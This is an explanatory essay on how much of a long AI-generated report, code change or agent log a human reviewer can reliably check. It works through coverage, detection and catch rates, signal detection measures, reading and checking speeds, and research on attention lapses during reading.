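# How Much of a Long AI Output a Human Reviewer Can Reliably Check

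## What it means for a reviewer to have checked an output

In human review of AI output, a person examines what an AI system has produced, such as a report, a code change or the log of an agent's actions, before anyone relies on it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe how policymakers, developers and deployers have converged on human review as a safeguard, but object that an overseer can be present without overseeing reliably. A reviewer with a long output and little time examines only part of it and misses some of the errors in that part. Judging how much protection a review gives therefore requires estimating both how much of the output went unexamined and how many errors the reviewer missed in the rest.

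Suppose an AI system writes a 12,000-word report containing 300 checkable claims, 15 of which are wrong. A checkable claim is the smallest statement, figure, code change or agent step that someone can judge right or wrong on its own. One reviewer has three hours to check the report, and signs an approval at the end. Neither the reviewer nor the recipient knows how many claims are wrong. What can the recipient conclude from the signature?

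### Opened, read, compared, caught

At its weakest, "reviewed" means that the reviewer opened the text, but it can also mean that the reviewer read it. Reading exposes contradictions, sums that do not add up and absurd figures, but it does not expose a wrong date that looks plausible. In a more demanding review, the reviewer compares each claim with its source by opening the cited filing, running the code, or checking the agent's report against what its tool returned. The recipient presumably wants to know whether the reviewer would have caught an error if there had been one. Comparing claims with sources does not guarantee this, because people sometimes open the right document, read the wrong row of a table and approve the claim.

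In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft, a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings. One compares the draft with the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. Both could truthfully mark the brief "reviewed", but the second analyst's copy would still contain the two wrong figures.

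Regulation has the same ambiguity. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect compliance tests to fall somewhere between checklists (whether the overseer has been trained, whether there is a stop button) and experiments that measure how many faulty outputs overseers detect. A checklist is cheap, but an organisation could pass one with reviewers who catch nothing. Experiments measure what matters, which is whether reviewers catch errors, but they are expensive and their results may not apply to other workplaces.

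In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose another test, in which the people responsible explain their work to an independent auditor, without AI help, before development continues. They consider approval without comprehension meaningless. Comprehension surely helps a reviewer notice a design that makes no sense, but testing it does not measure how many errors the reviewer catches. Someone can explain a training procedure well and still overlook a wrong constant in it.

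### Four measures and one review

Coverage is the share of checkable claims that the reviewer examined to a stated standard. The detection rate is the share of errors in the examined material that the reviewer found. The catch rate is the share of all errors in the output that the reviewer found, including any in material that doesn't count as examined. The verified fraction is the share of claims for which the reviewer would have caught any error with at least a stated probability.

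To see how far these can differ, suppose the reviewer in the invented example compared 60 claims with their sources, read another 180 without checking their sources, and never reached the last 60. (The actual split depends on the time available; these numbers are placeholders.) Suppose also that the 15 errors are spread evenly through the report, so the three groups contain 3, 9 and 3 of them, and that the reviewer catches 72% of the errors in the first group and 20% in the second. On average, the review then finds about four of the 15 errors.

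| Measure | Standard | Score in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The reviewer read the claim | 240 of 300 claims, 80% |
| Coverage | The reviewer compared the claim with its source | 60 of 300 claims, 20% |
| Detection rate | Among all claims read | About 4 of 12 errors, 33% |
| Detection rate | Among claims compared with a source | About 2 of 3 errors, 72% |
| Catch rate | Whole report | About 4 of 15 errors, 26% |
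| Verified fraction | At least a 70% chance of catching an error | 60 of 300 claims, 20% |
| Verified fraction | At least a 90% chance of catching an error | None |

Coverage and detection rate should be combined only when both use the same definition of a checked claim. A manager who wanted the review to look thorough could accurately report 80% coverage, counting every claim the reviewer read, and a 72% detection rate, counting only claims the reviewer compared with a source. Multiplying the two gives 58%, more than double the share of errors the reviewer actually caught.

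Researchers who study visual search make a similar distinction. *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search*, a 2019 study in which people looked for armed individuals in images, classifies misses by where the observer looked. A search error is a target the observer missed without ever looking directly at it. A recognition error is a target the observer looked at but judged harmless. In the invented review, about eleven errors remain, and only three were on pages the reviewer never reached. The reviewer read past the other eight, so spending more time on the remaining pages would have done little to catch them.

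Review can also get worse almost entirely because the reviewer checks less of the output. Lijo had an AI model check AI-written briefs, each containing nine figures, against company filings. When the instructions gave the drafter's error rate as a tenth of its true value, the checking model examined seven fewer of the nine figures, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. Lijo cautions that an experiment on one AI model is not direct evidence about people.

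### The catch-rate formula

The two losses combine in a sum over the ways in which the reviewer treated the material:

$$\text{catch rate} = \sum_i e_i \times a_i \times d_i$$

Here *i* runs over three groups of claims: those compared with a source, those only read, and those not read. For each group, *e* is its share of all errors, *a* is the chance that the reviewer was attentive when an error came up, and *d* is the chance that an attentive reviewer finds it. In the invented example, suppose the reviewer is attentive 90% of the time when comparing claims with sources and 80% of the time when only reading. When attentive, the reviewer has an 80% chance of finding an error by comparing and a 25% chance by only reading. The compared claims then contribute 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.144, the claims only read contribute 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.12, and the unread claims contribute nothing. The total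 is 0.264, so the reviewer would be expected to find about four errors in fifteen.

The first term is a share of errors, not of claims, so the catch rate can change while coverage stays the same. If ten of the fifteen errors were in the unread pages, four in the pages the reviewer only read, and one among the claims compared with sources, the catch rate would drop to about 10%. If the reviewer had guessed well which claims to compare with sources, and nine of the errors were among those 60 claims, five among those only read, and one in the unread pages, it would rise to about 50%.

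Attention can fail in several ways, which affect different parts of the formula. A lapse is a period when the reviewer keeps looking or clicking without taking in the content, which lowers *a*. An interruption is an outside event that takes the reviewer away from the material, so they examine fewer claims. Fatigue is the gradual decline in attention and accuracy as the work goes on, and it can lower both *a* and *d*. Because the formula multiplies averages, it will be somewhat inaccurate if attention tends to fail where errors are hardest to see, such as in a dense table.

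The chance that an attentive reviewer finds an error depends partly on how long they look, so it isn't a fixed trait of the person either. Lijo borrows a law from classical search theory, under which the chance of finding a defect within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find a defect that is there. With κ at five minutes, Lijo's illustrative value, a reviewer finds the defect 63% of the time in five minutes and 86% in ten, so the second five minutes adds only 23 percentage points. Other factors lower *d* however long the reviewer looks. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes between whether relevant information is available and whether the reviewer detects it, and a reviewer who cannot open the source has nothing to detect. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, makes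 detection less likely even when the source is open on the screen.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives a coarser version of this accounting for institutions such as patent offices. The coverage ratio is C/(VL), where *C* is the reviewer time available, *V* is the number of outputs, and *L* is the time needed to review each one properly. If an output contains an error with probability *p* and reviewers detect it with probability *d*, then Vp(1 − d) errors get through. When capacity runs short, some outputs go unreviewed or each gets a less thorough review, and Naito treats both as a fall in *d*. This is enough to count the errors that escape, but it is less useful for deciding whether to give a reviewer more hours or better access to sources, so the formula above keeps the terms separate.

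The reviewer can log coverage, but nobody can determine the detection rate or the catch rate from the finished review, because four corrections look the same whether the report held four errors or fifteen. The reviewer's confidence is not much help, since it does not reliably track detection. Measuring detection requires planted errors, which are known mistakes that someone deliberately puts into an output to see whether reviewers find them.

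### Hits, misses and false alarms

Missing an error is only one of the mistakes open to a reviewer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people decide whether a faint signal is present, also counts the opposite mistake. A flag on a wrong claim is a hit, and a wrong claim left standing is a miss. A flag on a correct claim is a false alarm. (A correct claim left alone goes by the name of correct rejection, since the reviewer rightly rejects the idea that something is amiss.)

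A reviewer who flags all 300 claims in the invented report catches all 15 errors, a detection rate of 100%, but also raises 285 false alarms. Whoever has to fix the report knows no more about where the errors are than before. Flagging nothing produces no false alarms but is just as useless.

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply signal detection theory to people who oversee AI. They distinguish sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell errors from correct outputs, from response bias, which is how readily they report an error given the same evidence. Sensitivity is usually measured as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate and z converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. (d′ is unrelated to the *d* in the catch-rate formula.) A reviewer who flags everything has equal hit and false-alarm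 rates, and therefore no sensitivity.

A high hit rate can hide a strong bias toward objecting. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models acting as overseers, reports a hit rate of 99% alongside a false-alarm rate of 58%. An overseer with those rates would flag about 180 claims in the invented report, of which 15 would be wrong. Its d′ is about 2.1. A reviewer with a hit rate of 72% and a false-alarm rate of 5% has a d′ of about 2.2, so the two tell right from wrong about equally well and differ mainly in how readily they object.

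Even the more restrained reviewer produces a fair number of false alarms, because errors are rare. In the invented example, 57 of the 60 claims compared with sources are correct, so a 5% false-alarm rate produces about three false alarms, alongside about two real errors caught. Each false alarm takes somebody's time, and if the reviewer "corrects" the claim without asking, the report gains an error. *Beyond Accuracy* also records whether the overseer gives the right reason for rejecting an error, since a generally suspicious overseer will reject some errors by accident. The same check would also be useful for human reviewers.

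### Why checking now limits the use of AI output

Editors and auditors already know these distinctions, but generative AI has made it faster to produce something that needs checking. Tate and Yang, in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, report from an industry panel that someone with a generative AI tool can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which a subject expert then spends hours correcting. They say the writer used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer the rest, and that these proportions have now reversed. These are the panel's impressions rather than measurements, but Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic model on the same asymmetry, in which the cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows while the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time.

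Software has gone furthest in this direction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. According to Fortune (2026), code review then replaced writing code as the constraint at Anthropic, and the company responded by assigning a team of Claude instances to review code.

The best longitudinal evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer (a pull request is a code change submitted for approval). Output per developer had nearly doubled by the tenth month. The load on each reviewer also roughly doubled, and the human review that remained was increasingly approval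 without comment. Reviewers may have checked carefully before approving without comment. The rates of reverted changes and later fixes stayed flat, which is evidence against a collapse in quality, but those rates include only the defects that someone later noticed.

Checking an AI's output uses up some of the time the AI saves. In *GDPval*, a benchmark of professional tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) found that an expert needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt at it. GPT-5 produced its attempts about 90 times faster than the experts, but the speed-up falls to between 1.12 and 1.39 times once the expert's review and the redoing of failed work are included. Newer models fail less often, but Lijo calculates that review time alone would cap the speed-up at 3.6 times even if every attempt passed. The calculation is optimistic in assuming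 that the expert recognises every attempt that is not good enough.

In Lijo's model, a worker knows the AI's error rate and weighs minutes of checking against the harm of a missed defect. As the AI improves, the worker checks less, so the whole gain is saved time rather than fewer missed defects. With Lijo's illustrative values, when the share of defective drafts falls from 10% to 1%, checking falls from about twelve minutes to under one, and the share of drafts that go out with a defect stays at about 0.85%. The exact constancy depends on the assumed detection curve. Making each check quicker, for instance by attaching sources or tests, does reduce the defects that get through in the model.

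## How many claims a reviewer has time to check

The number of claims a reviewer can check against their sources depends on the hours available, the time spent reading, and the time each check takes. Calculating the share of the output's claims this covers also requires counting them all, and two careful people can count the same page differently.

### Counting claims in text, code and logs

For text, a workable rule is to split a sentence wherever one part could be wrong while the rest is right. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) give the example of a sentence stating that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. That sentence makes two claims, because checking the one about spacecraft doesn't verify the one about moons. Business prose is often denser. "Revenue rose 12% to €4.1 million in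 2024, mainly because of new contracts in Spain" makes at least three claims, about the growth, the level and the cause. The year is part of each, since the same growth in a different year would be a different claim.

Splitting can also go too far and separate a claim from the conditions that make it true. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for comparing AI-written research reports, instructs its AI checker to preserve dates, scale, denominators and qualifications. The checker also gives separate verdicts on whether the cited source supports a claim and whether the claim is true. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for reports on research questions, because a cited paper may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. A reviewer who needs both answers needs time for two checks. In the invented example, a check only compares the claim with its cited source,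 so a faithful summary of a bad source would pass.

In a code change, the natural unit to count is a changed behaviour. Suppose a change renames a function in 150 places, raises a retry limit from three to five, and stops recording failed payments. Almost all of the altered lines belong to the renaming, but they amount to a single claim, that nothing else changed as a result, and automatic tests can largely check it. Deleting one line may be enough to stop failed payments being recorded, but that is a separate claim and probably the most important one.

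An agent's log needs similar pruning. The reviewer should check steps that changed something outside the agent's own working notes, such as deleting records, sending a message or altering a permission, and steps that the agent's conclusion depends on. For example, a mistyped database query might return no rows, leading the agent to report that no invoices are overdue. The query changed no records, but a reviewer who skipped it would miss the source of the error.

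### Coarse units and dependent claims

Huang and colleagues label whole sentences, and if any part of a sentence is contradicted or inconclusive, the whole sentence gets that label. They chose this because splitting sentences into smaller claims introduces its own mistakes. This is reasonable for scoring automatic fact-checkers, but it can inflate coverage in a human reviewer's log. Suppose the 300 claims in the invented report sit in 150 sentences, two to a sentence, and the reviewer compares one claim in each of 60 sentences with its source. A log kept by sentence would show 40% coverage (60 of 150), although the reviewer has checked only 20% of the claims (60 of 300). The *CompareDR* instructions guard against this by counting a source that supports only one component of a claim as partial support.

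Coarse units such as sentences also hide errors. A sentence with two wrong figures counts as one bad sentence, and a reviewer who corrects the first figure may well mark the sentence as fixed.

Even when an output is divided well into claims, some claims depend on one another. Sometimes one claim depends on another only for its citation. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written expert reports, has a procedure for tracing claims back to citations in earlier sentences or sections, because reports do not repeat a citation every time they rely on it. A human reviewer has to do the same tracing, which slows the check.

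A more serious problem arises when one claim is computed from another. Suppose the invented report gives a wrong market size on its second page and derives six later figures from it, so that seven of the 15 errors have one origin. A reviewer who checks the market size against its source can find all seven. A reviewer who checks the six later figures by redoing the arithmetic will pass every one, because the arithmetic is correct. If the reviewer picks claims at random and checks 22% of them, there is a 22% chance of picking the market size. The review then tends to go very well or quite badly, and an average catch rate describes neither outcome. It helps to note which claims are inputs to others and to compare those with an outside source. (Choosing which claims to check first is a larger subject, which a later section takes up.)

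The count should also include inferences. Two statements can both be accurate even though the second does not follow from the first, and a reviewer who checks only the statements will not check the inference.

### Errors with no place in the text

A reviewer can check every claim in a document and still miss what it leaves out. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, an analysis of the New York court system's rules on AI, separates errors of commission from errors of omission. An error of commission is present in the document, such as a fabricated citation, a misquoted source or a misstated holding, and a lawyer can check it against the legal record. An error of omission is something missing, such as a controlling authority the AI did not find or a material fact it did not mention. Nothing in the draft shows what is missing, and Williams argues that the only way to find it is to redo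 the work the tool was supposed to do.

The coverage calculation therefore doesn't account for omissions, because it counts only claims that appear in the report. A reviewer could check all 300 claims in the example report against their sources, for 100% coverage, and still approve a report that leaves out the most important fact. The 15 errors in the example are all in claims the report makes. If it also had five serious omissions, a reviewer who caught all 15 would have found 75% of its 20 errors.

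Going by the *GDPval* timings, assessing an AI's attempt may take only about a quarter of the time a reviewer would need to look for omissions by redoing the work.

Williams's "only way" is a little too strong, though. A reviewer with an independent list of what the report should contain, such as the client's questions or the subsidiaries named in an annual report, can compare that list with the report in a few minutes. And if the report states that a company faces three pending lawsuits, omitting a fourth makes the statement false, which the reviewer can discover by checking court records. Neither method finds a legal authority that nobody thought to list. Williams cites a New York judge who identified AI-generated filings that ignore controlling appellate authority as a major problem.

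Williams contrasts generated documents with technology-assisted review, in which software sorts a fixed set of documents by whether they are relevant to a case. Because the total is known, lawyers can estimate what share of the relevant documents the software found. A generated document is a single piece of writing with no such total, and Williams concludes that statistical methods do not apply. This seems right for omissions but goes too far for errors in what the document states, since a list of 300 claims is a fixed set that a reviewer can sample.

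When full verification costs too much, Williams sees several options for a lawyer:

- decline the task
- do without the tool
- use the tool only for parts of the work that the lawyer can verify
- verify everything, even if that means redoing it
- verify what is feasible and accept the remaining risk.

A reviewer with three hours for 12,000 words has in effect taken the last option. The approval would be more informative if the reviewer recorded how many claims they compared with sources and whether anyone had looked for omissions.

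### How fast people read

Estimates of reading time usually start from about 240 words a minute. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. This average is well below the 300 words a minute that textbooks often give as typical.

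Brysbaert's reading rate is probably still too fast for a reviewer. The participants, mostly university students, read for comprehension or pleasure, usually in tests that covered a few hundred words or lasted a minute or two. Brysbaert excluded studies of proofreading and of studying a text to retrieve facts, which are closer to what a reviewer does.

An older test that Brysbaert describes gives some idea of how much looking for errors slows reading. In the Minnesota Speed of Reading test, students had six minutes to read short paragraphs and tick off an awkward word near the end of each. They averaged 154 words a minute in 1928 and 130 in 1978. The passages were harder than those in some similar tests, which may explain part of the gap from 238 words a minute. At 130 words a minute, a 12,000-word report takes 92 minutes to read, compared with 50 minutes at 240.

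### How long one check takes

Si and colleagues timed 80 people as they judged whether claims were true or false. They split the participants into five groups of 16, gave each group different material, and had every participant check 20 claims with no time limit. Participants given ten paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia took 2.53 minutes per claim, while those given an explanation written by ChatGPT took 1.01 minutes. Because the researchers decided what each group saw, this is fairly good evidence that the material caused the difference in speed.

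Even the slower group was probably not reading everything. Ten paragraphs averaging 188 words would take nearly eight minutes at Brysbaert's rate, so the participants must have skimmed or stopped once they found what they needed. They also had no searching to do, as the passages came with the claim. (For about a fifth of the claims, the passages lacked some of the necessary evidence.)

People who had the passages were right 73% of the time overall, and people who had ChatGPT's explanation were right 74% of the time. When the explanation was wrong, accuracy was 35% among people who relied on it and 54% among people who had the passages. A reviewer who relies on the explanation, which takes about a minute per claim, can check more claims but will do worst on those where the explanation is wrong.

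Other measurements fall in a similar range. In a user study of *Scrutinizer* (2020), a tool for checking numerical claims against data tables, people verified an average of seven claims in 20 minutes by hand and 23 with the tool, or about 2.9 and 0.9 minutes per claim. These counts include wrong verdicts. In *HoT* (2025), an experiment on highlighting the facts an AI answer relies on, people took 62 seconds to judge an answer without highlights and about 15 seconds less with them. The questions were arithmetic and reading comprehension, and a two-minute limit kept the average down.

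*Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) is closer to ordinary reviewing, because its 22 participants worked on whole articles and chose which claims to investigate. They gave an average of 6.0 verdicts in sessions of 24.3 minutes, or about four minutes per verdict, including reading time. They investigated 156 claims but gave only 133 verdicts, and they judged 15 of those claims unverifiable, so some checks took time without settling the claim. Because participants chose their own claims, the study can't show what made them fast or slow.

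Two minutes per check is therefore plausible but somewhat optimistic, unless the sources are already open at the right page. For difficult material, it may be far too short. Huang and colleagues report that verifying a single claim in a research report can take hours, and their experts checked only a sample of 40 claims per report.

### Lines per hour in software inspection

Software engineers have studied reviewing pace for decades, usually measuring it in lines of code per hour. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of 371 and 246 programs from the Personal Software Process, a method in which developers record and review their own work. At the recommended pace of 200 lines an hour or less, reviews found nearly two-thirds of the defects in designs and more than half of those in code. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews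 Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), which uses data from courses in the same method, reports that design reviews found 53% of design defects.

Pace remained a significant factor after Kemerer and Paulk adjusted for developer ability and other variables. This is still a correlation, because they analysed existing records and did not assign developers to review quickly or slowly. A developer might review slowly because the code is confusing, or because they are careful in other ways that the data do not capture. The percentages may also be too high, since the total leaves out defects that nobody found.

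At the recommended 200 lines an hour, a reviewer can cover 600 lines in three hours, but professional reviews have often involved much more code. Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues examined 340 reviews at a Lucent development centre in Nuremberg for *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting* (1999). The median code review there covered 1,450 lines, which would take one person more than seven hours at that pace. Reviewers usually spent two to eight person-hours on preparation, and most reviews involved three people.

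Laitenberger and colleagues used path analysis, which estimates the strength of each link in an assumed causal diagram. In code reviews, the standardised link between preparation effort and defects found was 0.56, while the direct link between code size and defects found was 0.13 and not statistically significant. The link between code size and preparation effort was 0.29, so reviewers did not increase their preparation in proportion to the size of the code. Extra preparation also brought diminishing returns.

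More preparation surely helps reviewers find more defects to some extent, but causation may also run the other way, since a reviewer who keeps finding defects has a reason to keep looking. The researchers caution that a good fit does not prove their model. They also counted the defects found without knowing how many there were, so their result does not show what share of the defects reviewers caught.

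Kemerer and Paulk also point out a problem in some earlier work, which used code size to calculate both reviewing speed and effectiveness. Suppose two reviewers each find five defects in an hour, one in 100 lines and the other in 400. The first has found 50 defects per thousand lines and the second 12.5. Plotting defects per line against lines per hour would then suggest that faster reviewing is less effective, even if the longer code just had fewer defects per line. Kemerer and Paulk avoid this problem by measuring the share of defects found.

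### The time budget for the invented report

The number of claims that a reviewer can compare with their sources is

$$n = \frac{T - W/r}{t}$$

where *T* is the time available, *W* is the length of the output in words, *r* is the reading rate and *t* is the average time for one check. Dividing *n* by the total number of claims gives coverage.

In the invented example, the reviewer has 180 minutes, reads all 12,000 words once, and spends the remaining time checking claims. Reading at 240 words a minute takes 50 minutes, which leaves 130. At two minutes a check, that is enough for 65 of the 300 claims, or 22%. These figures replace the earlier placeholder split.

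| Time per check | Claims compared with a source | Coverage | Errors among them, if evenly spread | Time to read the report and compare all 300 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 130 | 43% | 6.5 of 15 | 5 h 50 min |
| 2 minutes | 65 | 22% | 3.3 of 15 | 10 h 50 min |
| 5 minutes | 26 | 9% | 1.3 of 15 | 25 h 50 min |

The fourth column shows how many errors the reviewer has a chance to catch by comparison, and some of those will still get past.

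Reading speed matters less than the time per check. At the 130 words a minute of the Minnesota test, the reviewer would have 88 minutes left and could compare about 44 claims, or 15%, at two minutes each. Raising the time per check to five minutes reduces the number of claims compared by considerably more than reading at that speed does.

The average time per claim can also mislead if a few claims are very slow to check. Suppose five of the claims the reviewer picks need 20 minutes each and the rest need two. The slow ones take 100 minutes, the reviewer checks 15 more in the remaining half hour, and coverage falls to 20 claims, or 7%. A reviewer under pressure will be inclined to skip the slow claims in order to check more, which is a problem if the AI is most likely to get the slow ones wrong.

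In this example, reading the whole output first is clearly better than skipping the initial reading. A reviewer who skipped it could compare 90 claims instead of 65, but would not look at the other 210 at all. Using the earlier invented figure of an 80% chance of catching an error by comparison, skipping the reading would catch more errors only if reading alone caught fewer than about 9% of the errors in claims that are read but not compared. The example assumes 25% for an attentive reader. Reading first also gives the reviewer the context needed to understand individual claims, which this calculation ignores. For a much longer output, the answer could change because reading might take all the available time.

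All of these coverage figures are upper limits. A reviewer could reach them only if sources opened immediately, corrections took no time to write down and, most importantly, the reviewer's attention never lapsed in three hours.

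## How often a reviewer's attention lapses

*Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading* (Mézière, Hautala and colleagues, 2025) cites the usual estimate from earlier research that people's minds wander for around 20–40% of the time they spend reading. Mind wandering means thinking about something unrelated to the text, usually without intending to, while the eyes keep moving along the lines.

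Most participants in this research are students reading material a researcher chose, often with nothing at stake, so the estimate may not apply to a paid expert checking an AI's report.

### Probes and self-reports

Researchers can't observe mind wandering directly, so they usually ask about it. The standard method is the thought probe, an on-screen question, shown at a moment the reader can't predict, about whether their mind was on the text. If the moments are random, the share of probes at which people report drifting estimates the share of time they spent drifting.

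Probes don't measure how long each lapse lasts. A rate of 30% could come from many lapses of a few seconds or from a few lapses of several minutes. A reviewer might read one claim inattentively during a short lapse, or a whole page during a long one.

Researchers can also have readers press a key whenever they notice their attention drifting. This counts only the lapses readers notice, which are typically a small proportion of the total, as Zedelius, Broadway and Schooler (2015) point out in *Motivating meta-awareness of mind wandering*. Chevet, Baccino and colleagues (2022), in *What breaks the flow of reading?*, used this method with 69 people who read two Sherlock Holmes stories, 15,757 words in all, on a computer at home. They caught themselves drifting 14.6 times on average in sessions of about 84 minutes, or roughly once every six minutes, which is best treated as a minimum. The count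 varied a great deal from person to person, presumably in part because some people are better at noticing their lapses.

Both methods also depend on people answering honestly and understanding the question the same way. Someone who is half thinking about lunch while following the argument could reasonably answer either yes or no.

### Difficult and dull material

In *Mind wandering increases linearly with text difficulty*, Kahmann, Ozuer and colleagues (2021) analysed data from 89 students who read ten passages about animals and history, at five levels of difficulty from about sixth grade to the end of university. The students spent three minutes on each passage and were asked once during it whether their mind was wandering. They said yes 38.9% of the time, which is near the top of the usual range. Each step up in difficulty multiplied the odds of mind wandering (the chance of a yes divided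 by the chance of a no) by 1.29. For a typical student, that works out at about a 27% chance of mind wandering on the easiest passages and 50% on the hardest.

Kahmann and colleagues expected readers' minds to wander during the easiest passages too, because easy reading leaves spare capacity for other thoughts, but they did not find this. Earlier experiments had conflicting results. In one, students' minds wandered more during easy texts, at least if they expected the texts to be uninteresting.

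Difficulty may matter mainly because hard texts are less interesting. The students rated their interest in each passage on a five-point scale, and the effect of difficulty disappeared once Kahmann and colleagues added these ratings to their model. Each extra point of interest cut the odds of mind wandering by more than half. However, the students rated the passages after reading them, so some may have called a passage dull because they had missed most of it.

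Either explanation is a problem for review. A reviewer is likely to find a report's conclusions more interesting than its notes on method, but the conclusions depend on the denominators and exclusions in those notes. The reviewer may therefore pay the least attention to the notes, where errors are hardest to see.

People don't always make mistakes when their minds wander, though. In the experiments of *In pursuit of off-task thought* (2013), people read words aloud or named colours, and they performed no worse just before reporting that their minds had wandered. Those tasks are largely automatic, unlike checking a figure against a table. *Mind wandering during attention performance* (2017) reports that people whose minds wandered more understood less of what they read, but the correlation was modest (−0.25). A mind-wandering rate of 30% therefore doesn't mean that a reader misses 30% of errors.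 Experiments with planted errors measure the miss rate more directly.

### Reading on through nonsense

Schad, Nuthmann and Engbert (2012), in *Your mind wanders weakly, your mind wanders deeply*, had 30 German high-school students read 50 children's stories, about 17,500 words. Each student's copy contained 48 sentences with errors. The students knew to expect errors, had seen examples of each type, and were supposed to press the space bar whenever they noticed an error. They missed 39% of the errors in the first half of the session and 44% in the second. False alarms were rare, at 7% and 3% of the error-free comparison sentences.

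The errors were not subtle. In one sentence, a boy was always thinking of buying hamsters for the school bathroom. In another passage, a boy welcomed the guests on behalf of his class, and in the next sentence he never welcomed them. Readers noticed invented words most easily, followed by statements that conflicted with common knowledge, and then contradictions between neighbouring sentences. They did worst on gibberish, which consisted of sentences whose nouns had been swapped.

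Schad and colleagues think this pattern reflects different depths of inattention. In a weak lapse, the reader still recognises the words but no longer combines them into a meaning. In a deep lapse, even word recognition suffers. If this is right, a reviewer could fix a typo on every page while taking in little of the argument, so the corrections would be poor evidence that the reviewer had followed it.

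Haste does not seem to explain the misses. The students took 2 hours and 45 minutes on average, about as long as the review in the invented example, which works out at roughly 106 words a minute. This is less than half of Brysbaert's average for English non-fiction. (German words tend to be longer, but these were stories from elementary-school textbooks.)

The researchers wanted attention to lapse, so they advertised the experiment as "relaxed reading" and gave participants an easy chair, a footstool and a dim screen. A reviewer looking for errors at a desk would probably miss fewer than 40% of errors this obvious. But the errors in an AI report are usually less obvious. For example, a sentence with a wrong date can still make sense. Errors are also less frequent in the invented report, with one per 800 words compared with one per 354 in the experiment.

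Zedelius and colleagues found far fewer misses. They had 136 university students read a story written for second-graders, which appeared one word at a time as they pressed the space bar. At 28 points the nouns changed places and the story turned to gibberish, which continued until the reader reported it or five sentences had passed. The 106 students in the main analysis completely missed about 1.5 of the 28 passages on average, or 5%. When they noticed the gibberish, they took an average of 1.63 sentences to report it.

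The two results are closer than they look, because Schad's readers had one bad sentence to notice and Zedelius's had up to five. If readers were equally likely to notice at every sentence, an average of 1.63 sentences would imply about a 60% chance each time. They would then miss the first bad sentence in about 40% of passages, which is close to the share that Schad's readers missed. The comparison is rough because some readers may have suspected something in the first sentence but waited for the second before pressing the key.

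The same calculation suggests that some lapses last longer than a sentence. If the chance of noticing had stayed at 60% for each sentence, only about 1% of the passages would have gone unnoticed for five sentences, rather than the observed 5%. Four participants who each missed more than a third of the passages account for part of the difference, but without them the figure is still about 4%. Since a wrong figure in a report often appears only once, Schad's experiment is probably the better guide to what a reviewer would miss.

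Zedelius and colleagues also tested whether money helps. They told some participants that an eye tracker, which was fake, could verify their reports of mind wandering, and offered some of these people up to $5 for accurate reports. People paid for accuracy caught themselves drifting more often than the control group, but they were no better at noticing gibberish. Unlike a reviewer, they could not go back in the text, so realising that they had drifted came too late to help. Because the money rewarded accurate reports of drifting, the experiment doesn't show what would happen if an employer paid reviewers for each error they found.

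### Eye movements as a sign of inattention

Eye movements differ somewhat between attentive and inattentive reading. If they distinguished the two reliably, an organisation could record its reviewers' gaze and have them reread the pages where their attention had lapsed. Schad and colleagues found that attentive readers looked longer at the last word of a phrase or sentence and, in the second half of the session, at long, rare words. These differences shrank before errors that readers missed, in some analyses over the preceding 20 words, so attention had often lapsed before the reader reached the error. The researchers used the time a reader spent on a single long word to predict whether that reader would miss an invented word about five seconds later, and were correct in at most 68.3% of cases.

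Reichle reported in *Eye Movements During Mindless Reading* (2010) that when people's minds wander, they look at words for longer, and the time they spend depends less on the words themselves. That experiment had only four participants, though each read a whole novel. Later studies have not consistently found longer looking times. Mézière and colleagues combined 16 datasets and found that only two of 11 eye-movement measures differed reliably between attentive and inattentive reading. In the table below, a fixation is a moment when the eye rests on one spot.

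| Measure | Datasets | Standardised difference (positive = higher when attentive) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixations per word | 4 | 0.90 | 0.30 to 1.50 |
| Share of words skipped | 7 | −0.24 | −0.40 to −0.07 |
| Average fixation duration | 6 | −0.41 | −0.92 to 0.11 |
| Time to read the passage | 3 | −0.23 | −0.52 to 0.06 |
| Time on a word before first leaving it | 8 | 0.02 | −0.12 to 0.16 |
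| Number of blinks | 7 | 0.01 | −0.21 to 0.23 |

Even the largest difference, 0.90 standard deviations in fixations per word, leaves considerable overlap between attentive and inattentive reading. If fixations per word were normally distributed with the same spread in both states, a randomly chosen attentive stretch of reading would have more fixations per word than a randomly chosen inattentive one only about 74% of the time.

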